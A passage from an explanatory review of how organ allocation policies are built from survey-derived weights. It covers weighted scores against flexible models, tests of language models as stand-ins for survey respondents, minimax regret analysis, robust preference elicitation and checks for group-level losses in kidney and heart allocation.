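A decision tree is a flowchart of questions about the patients, and a random forest combines many such trees. The new model was at most one percentage point more accurate than the ordinary weighted score on real people. It was four points more accurate on simulated people, but the researchers had simulated them using the same kinds of rule that the model was designed to find.

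The new model may describe people's reasoning better even when its predictions are no more accurate. One simulated decision-maker gave a point for having dependants and another for waiting more than six years, and the fitted curves showed both jumps. For a real participant, the curves suggested that having any dependants mattered much more than how many, and that years gained counted only when a patient had no dependants. The model predicted 78% of this person's choices, compared with 76% for the weighted score. But nobody knows what rule the participant used, and different rules can lead to nearly the same choices. The researchers could have shown participants their own curves and asked whether they recognised them, and suggest that future studies do something similar.

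### Why designers might keep the simple score

The strongest argument for a weighted score is that it predicts people's choices almost as well as anything else. It got about nine in ten right in the kidney data and about three in four in the heart study. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question again.

Averaging many people's judgements can also smooth out their cut-offs. Suppose a third of respondents start counting waiting time after two years, a third after four and a third after six. Each person's rule has a sudden jump, but average support for a patient rises in three smaller steps, which a straight line fits fairly well. A weighted score might therefore describe a population better than it describes any one person in it.

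Overall accuracy can hide errors, though. Two models that each predict 90% of a person's choices could still disagree about as many as one pair of patients in five. The errors may fall mainly on one kind of patient. If people give weight to having children only when a patient is young, a weighted score will give older parents too much credit and younger ones too little. Designers should check errors separately for different kinds of patient, and add an item to the score where the errors form a pattern.

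Another advantage of a weighted score is that anyone can inspect the weights. A patient can see how many points each fact added, and a lawyer can see whether the policy penalises a disability. In the interviews by Keswani and colleagues, 17 of 20 participants wanted any use of AI in kidney allocation to be cautious, and many of them wanted human oversight. Being able to inspect the weights is a good reason to prefer a weighted score to a neural network, but a weaker reason to prefer it to the model by Cousins and colleagues, since a committee could publish that model's curves much as the OPTN publishes rating scales.

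Flexible models also need more data. McElfresh and colleagues tested a neural network and a weighted score by measuring the typical probability each assigned to the answer a person went on to choose. Guessing equally among the three options, the two patients and a coin flip, would have given 33%. With 400 training answers from 20 people, the network assigned 21% and the weighted score 41%. With 2,000 answers from 100 people, the network did better, at 46% against 39%. A small panel of patients and doctors would therefore probably need a simple formula, while a national survey could support a more flexible one.

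Designers with plenty of data can use a flexible model to improve a simple one. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) did this with part of the Moral Machine data. The researchers trained a neural network, compared its predictions with those of a simple choice model, and added the features that the simple model had missed. This closed much of the gap between the two models. A health service could do the same and still publish a formula that people can read.

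### Language models as stand-ins for respondents

A language model could answer thousands of survey questions cheaply, without getting tired or dropping out. It might also have learned some of people's more complicated reasoning from human writing. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models answer as real respondents do, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, and three versions of Gemini (1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro).

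The researchers gave the models the 28 pairs from the kidney exchange survey. All the models matched people's choices of the two most favoured and two least favoured kinds of patient. But people generally gave more weight to age than to drinking, while many of the models gave more weight to drinking. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, and both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient.

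Dickerson and colleagues contrast DeepSeek's rigid priority for the young with people's willingness to make exceptions. But in the original survey, majorities also favoured the younger patient in every such pair. The difference, then, is that many respondents disagreed with the majority.

The models generally understated this kind of disagreement. In another set of 14 pairs, people went against the majority 17% of the time, while the models gave their own less common answer between 0.2% and 6% of the time. A designer who treated repeated answers from one model as a sample of the public would get badly distorted weights, because an 83% majority means odds of about 5 to 1 and a 99% majority means odds of 99 to 1.

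The models also rarely chose to flip a coin. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often, but still much less often than people. When the researchers replaced the coin with options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", the models seldom chose those either.

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller models, training them further on 3,960 answers from the 132 people in each group of the second experiment by McElfresh and colleagues. The best of the four, Qwen 3 14B, went from predicting 58% of new answers to 77% when people had to choose a patient, and from 45% to 66% when they could flip a coin. A decision tree, which is a much simpler method, scored 78% and 64% after training on the same answers, so the language model had no clear advantage for a survey with only three attributes.

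Fine-tuning taught the models to choose a coin flip, but they were poor at predicting when people would choose one. More than 60% of the models' coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and the models failed to predict more than 75% of people's coin flips. This may be partly because they were given only the two patients' details, and nothing about the person whose answer they were predicting.

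### Newer models and the question of blame

In August 2026, the same group, without Dickerson, published tests of 12 newer models in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026). The models were GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, Gemma 4, GPT-OSS, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3. The group ran seven of them both with and without extended reasoning before the answer, for a total of 19 versions. Neither study covers models released since then.

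In the main test, two patients needed a kidney and were identical except that one used to smoke, drink heavily or use drugs. The doctor expected both to do equally well after a transplant. In an earlier study, 68% of people gave the kidney to the patient without this history. The models decided at random 83% of the time.

This looks like the opposite of the earlier result, in which models hardly ever flipped a coin. Hosseini and colleagues tried "flip a coin" and other wordings, and the models still preferred a random choice. They conclude that the scenario made the difference, because its patients differed only in past behaviour. The newer models might treat drinking or smoking mainly as a sign of how well treatment will work. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning always chose at random for kidneys, but it favoured the non-smoker 85% of the time in a version about hip surgery, where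 smoking made healing harder. Few other models changed much, so this is only a partial explanation.

The models held patients as responsible for their behaviour as people did, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. But on a seven-point scale, the models gave an average rating of 5.6 to the statement that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of the patient's behaviour, while people gave it 3.9.

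Larger models don't necessarily solve this problem. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model versions and found that making a model ten times larger brought its answers about 21% closer to people's. Models with extended reasoning were closer still. In the kidney scenarios, however, models with extended reasoning were further from people's answers than the others, choosing the patient without the unhealthy history only 9% of the time, compared with 25%.

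Many ethicists would prefer the models' answer, because it doesn't punish patients for past behaviour that no longer affects their prospects. A health service could adopt that rule and defend it on those grounds, but it couldn't honestly call it the public's preference, since most of the people asked had chosen otherwise.

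## How much error in the weights a policy can tolerate

Weights change when researchers repeat a survey, reword it, recruit different people or fit a different formula. The change matters only if it leads to a different policy, and matters a lot only if that policy is much worse for patients. In the kidney exchange simulations, two sets of scores with very different spacing produced almost the same matches because both ranked the patients in the same order. In the lung example, the 2026 increase in the weight on nearness was enough to reverse the order of two patients.

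### Two policies and a range of weights

Suppose a health service has to choose between two policies, P and Q, and judges them on life years and equity, each scored from 0 to 1. P scores 0.9 on life years and 0.5 on equity, while Q scores 0.7 and 0.8. If life years have a weight of w and equity has the rest, the total scores are:

P: 0.9w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.4w

Q: 0.7w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.1w

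The two are equal when w is 0.6, and P is better when w is higher. Regret is the value the health service loses by using a policy chosen under the wrong weights. It equals the best score any available policy could get minus the score of the policy in use, with both scores calculated under the right weights.

| Right weight on life years | Score of P | Score of Q | Regret from using P | Regret from using Q |
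|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.720 | 0.745 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.760 | 0.735 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.75 | 0.800 | 0.725 | 0 | 0.075 |

If one survey gives a weight of 0.65 and another gives 0.75, P is the better policy under both. If the surveys give 0.55 and 0.65, the better policy depends on which survey is used, although the weights are still 0.1 apart. Even then, mistakenly using P when the right weight is 0.55 loses only 0.025.

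Whether a regret of 0.025 is small depends on what the scales measure. In the heart survey by Zilberstein and colleagues, the scale for life years ran from 5 to 22 per heart. With a weight of 0.55, a regret of 0.025 is worth about 0.8 life years per heart, or roughly 2,700 life years a year at the number of transplants the survey assumed, which few people would call small. Designers should convert regret into life years, deaths or transplants before deciding how much to accept.

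### Choosing without knowing the right weight

Suppose the right weight could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75. P's regret is then at most 0.05, and Q's is at most 0.075. The minimax regret rule picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is P. When scores are weighted sums, the largest regret occurs at one end of the range or, with more than two outcomes, at a corner of the region of plausible weights, so designers need to check only those points.

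Another cautious rule is to maximise the worst-case score. It would pick Q, which never scores below 0.725 in this range, while P can fall to 0.70. However, these minimums occur at different weights, and P would score 0.80 at the weight where Q scores 0.725. Regret compares the policies under the same weights, which seems more sensible when the designers are unsure of the weights.

Minimax regret depends heavily on the ends of the range of weights, so one odd survey can change the result. If a further survey gave a weight of 0.4, P's largest regret would rise to 0.1 and the rule would select Q instead. The result also depends on which policies are compared. If a third policy, R, scored 0.6 on life years and 1.0 on equity, the largest regrets over the original range would be 0.10 for P, 0.075 for Q and 0.10 for R. The rule would then select Q, even though Q would no longer be the best policy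 at any weight. Q may be a reasonable compromise, but a designer who had called P safe would have to check again whenever a new option appeared.

If designers can say how likely each weight is, they can simply choose the policy that scores best at the average weight, because that policy has the lowest expected regret. If 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75 were equally likely, the average would be 0.65, and the health service would choose P.

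All these calculations treat differences between surveys as errors in estimating one correct set of weights. But one survey may give 0.55 and another 0.65 because they reached groups with different values. In that case, low regret means neither group would lose much, by its own values, under the other's policy. This may make a compromise easier, but it doesn't show which group is right.

### Asking only what affects the choice

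To choose between P and Q, designers only need to know whether the weight on life years is above 0.6. A question that distinguishes 0.65 from 0.75 can't change the decision. Asking a respondent directly to choose between P and Q would settle it for that person.

*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method that selects questions in this way. The method starts with every set of weights a person might have and looks for the pairwise comparisons that would most improve its final recommendation if the answers were the least helpful possible. It can either maximise the worst-case score or minimise the worst-case regret, and the paper shows that the best questions depend on which goal is chosen.

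In 2020, Johnston, Blessenohl and Vayanos adapted this approach for committees that allocate critical care beds to covid patients (*Preference Elicitation and Aggregation to Aid with Patient Triage*). They simulated 25 policies with British data. Each policy ranked patients by age and days waited, using randomly generated cut-offs and scores. The outcomes included life years saved, and the chances of getting a bed and of surviving at different ages. Their system chose which committee member to ask and what to ask. It then added up the members' values and recommended the policy with the lowest worst-case regret for the group.

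The researchers tested the system on ten simulated pairs of committee members, with up to ten questions per pair. When the system adapted its questions to earlier answers, its worst result was better than the best result from random questions. But the simulated members never contradicted themselves, and the system was built on the assumption that different members' values can be measured on a common scale.

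Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested the approach with online workers, this time aiming for the highest worst-case score. They analysed answers from 193 people, about half of whom said they worked in healthcare. Each person answered ten comparisons selected by the method and ten random ones, with three unrelated puzzles in between. They then saw the policy recommended from each set of answers and said which they preferred, if either. Of the 155 people with a preference, 94 chose the policy based on the selected questions and 61 chose the other. The remaining 38 had no preference, in some cases because both sets of answers had led to the same policy.

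The selected questions helped modestly. They raised the average worst-case score from 0.52 to 0.60, but nearly a third of all participants preferred the policy based on random questions. The true advantage may be somewhat larger, because random slips in the final answer would make the two methods look more alike. A more serious problem is that the calculation included two measures of inequality between age groups that participants never saw, so the system could give weight to something nobody had knowingly judged.

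The study also gives some idea of how often different values lead to different policies. Two-thirds of the participants gave a unique series of answers. A few policies were popular in the final question, but the choices still varied a lot. If these participants had all ended up with the same policy, there would have been little point in measuring their values so carefully.

### When the answers contain errors

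In *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery*, Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu (2025) applied minimax regret to US policies for allocating kidneys from deceased donors. They simulated 20 scoring policies based on time on dialysis, expected life years gained, antibodies and age. For each policy they recorded 22 outcomes, such as transplants and deaths by race and gender. The method would select a few of these policies for a committee member to rate from 0 to 1.

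Worst-case regret is scaled to equal 1 with no questions and no errors, and 0 if the member rated every policy. Eight well-chosen questions would reduce it to 0.40 if the ratings contained no errors, but only from 1.32 to 0.90 if the errors could add up to 0.1. The selected questions still did better than random ones in over 90% of comparisons, as long as the method considered enough possible recommendations.

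An error of 0.1 is very small, because it is the total allowed across all 20 policies. A single rating of 0.6 that should have been 0.7 would use it up, and anyone rating policies on 22 outcomes would probably make larger mistakes. But the calculations involve no real respondents and assume that the errors fall where they do the most harm, so a real committee would probably lose less. They also let every outcome count either for or against a policy, and so allow for someone who would prefer more deaths. Designers could exclude such views in advance, which might lower the worst-case regret before they asked any questions.

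Zilberstein and colleagues instead tried to measure the weights accurately. In simulations, their method reached a given accuracy with fewer questions than an older method based on minimax regret. The test is somewhat unfair to the older method, which was designed to find a good option and may stop refining its estimates of weights that don't affect the choice. But designers can reuse accurate weights when someone proposes a policy like R. A health service with a short, settled list of policies should ask questions that help it choose between them, while one that expects to keep redesigning its policy has more reason to measure the weights.

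### Testing many policies

The heart study's results allow a rough check of how much the weights matter. Someone who cared only about life years would lose about 0.006 under the learned policy compared with the rule that maximises life years. Someone who cared only about patients from distressed communities would lose 0.09 under the life-years rule compared with the learned policy. No other weights produce a larger loss in either direction. Someone who cared about only these two outcomes would prefer the learned policy if they gave distressed communities more than about 7% of the weight. The learned policy is therefore the safer of the two, even if the survey measured the weights badly. But retraining the policy under different weights might produce a third option that some people would much prefer to both, so the full regret could be larger.

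Designers have to simulate many policies to search for such options. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) worked with the OPTN's kidney committee and cut the time to simulate a year of allocation from over six hours to about 15 seconds. Their paper, *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, presents results from 50,000 simulations. If each covered one year, a single computer would have needed more than 34 years to run them at the old speed and less than nine days at the new one. The paper highlights four policies that balance the committee's aims differently. Committee members could also explore the results and optimise policies themselves on an interactive website.

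The faster program uses the same model as the old one, so it has the same faults. Some models are not good enough for this kind of test. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR) found that all the simulators it tried had limited ability to reproduce historical pancreas data for most research questions, and it advised the pancreas committee to evaluate policies by other methods. If a simulator can't reproduce what happened under a known policy, low regret between two new policies is weak evidence that the choice between them doesn't matter.

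### Losses that an average hides

Regret is usually calculated from totals, so small gains for many patients can cancel out a large loss for a few. Suppose two surveys lead to two policies, S and T:

| Patients | Number | Transplant rate under S | Transplant rate under T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to match | 900 | 60% | 62% |
| Hard to match | 100 | 50% | 32% |
| All | 1,000 | 59% | 59% |

Both policies produce 590 transplants. If the objective function counts only transplants, the regret from choosing either policy is zero. But under T, hard-to-match patients lose more than a third of their chance of a transplant.

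Simulations with real data show milder versions of this. The life-years rule for hearts had a much higher total score than the existing policy, but it would give hard-to-match patients nearly 60 fewer transplants, based on the yearly totals in the survey. *A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany* describes a test of ending a European programme that directs kidneys from older donors to older patients. Transplant survival improved slightly overall and waiting times became less unequal for younger adults, but older patients had less access to transplants.

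To find these losses, designers can calculate each group's outcomes under every candidate policy and report the largest fall for any group alongside the overall regret. They should include groups that the objective function leaves out, such as age groups in the heart study, because a policy can make those groups worse off without scoring lower. They should run each simulation several times, since a small group's results can vary a lot by chance.

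Another useful measure is the number of organs that would go to a different patient. Two policies can give every group the same transplant rate and still select different people within each group. The difference is hard on those who miss out, but it resembles a lottery between similar patients. A fall in a group's transplant rate is worse, because its members have a lower chance of a transplant from the start.

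### A practical test

To test whether weights are stable enough to use, designers can measure them in several contexts. They could ask the same people on different days, change the wording of the questions, and survey different groups. If they want to use the weights for more than one scarce resource, they should ask about each one. They can then optimise a policy under each set of weights and score every policy under every set, which gives a table of regrets like the one for P and Q.

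If every set of weights leads to the same policy, the differences between them don't matter for this decision. If the policies differ, but the largest regret is small in real units and no group loses much, any of the policies is defensible. The health service could choose by minimax regret or use the average weights. But if rewording a question would take a large share of transplants away from some group, the survey results aren't enough to settle the choice. Designers could then ask more questions near the point where the choice changes, or a committee could decide and give its reasons.

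Someone should decide what counts as small before seeing the results, so that nobody can relax the limits to save a favoured policy. For hearts, a committee might accept a loss of up to 0.2 life years per heart and a fall of up to two percentage points in any group's transplant rate. The difference between the learned policy and the life-years rule is within the first limit, but well over the second for patients from distressed communities. If two surveys led to these two policies, the weights would fail the test.

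The test can detect only errors that differ between the surveys, so weights that pass it may still be wrong. If every survey forces people to choose between patients they consider equal, for example, the results may agree but share the same bias.

Designers should also decide in advance what would lead them to repeat the survey. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of US organ allocation, notes that the existing priority scores are largely static and hard to update as clinical needs change. Designers don't need a new survey if the supply of donors rises or doctors get better at predicting survival, because they can keep the weights and optimise the policy again. If hospitals stop following the policy, as happened with lungs, new weights from the public probably won't fix the problem.

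A new survey makes more sense when outcomes fall outside the range respondents considered, when a new treatment changes what an attribute means for patients, or when a group's losses pass the agreed limit. Designers could also repeat a few questions every year and set a threshold for the answers. For P and Q, a suitable threshold would be a weight of 0.45 on life years. If the right weight could be lower than that, and 0.75 were still the highest plausible weight, P's largest regret would exceed Q's and minimax regret would no longer favour P.
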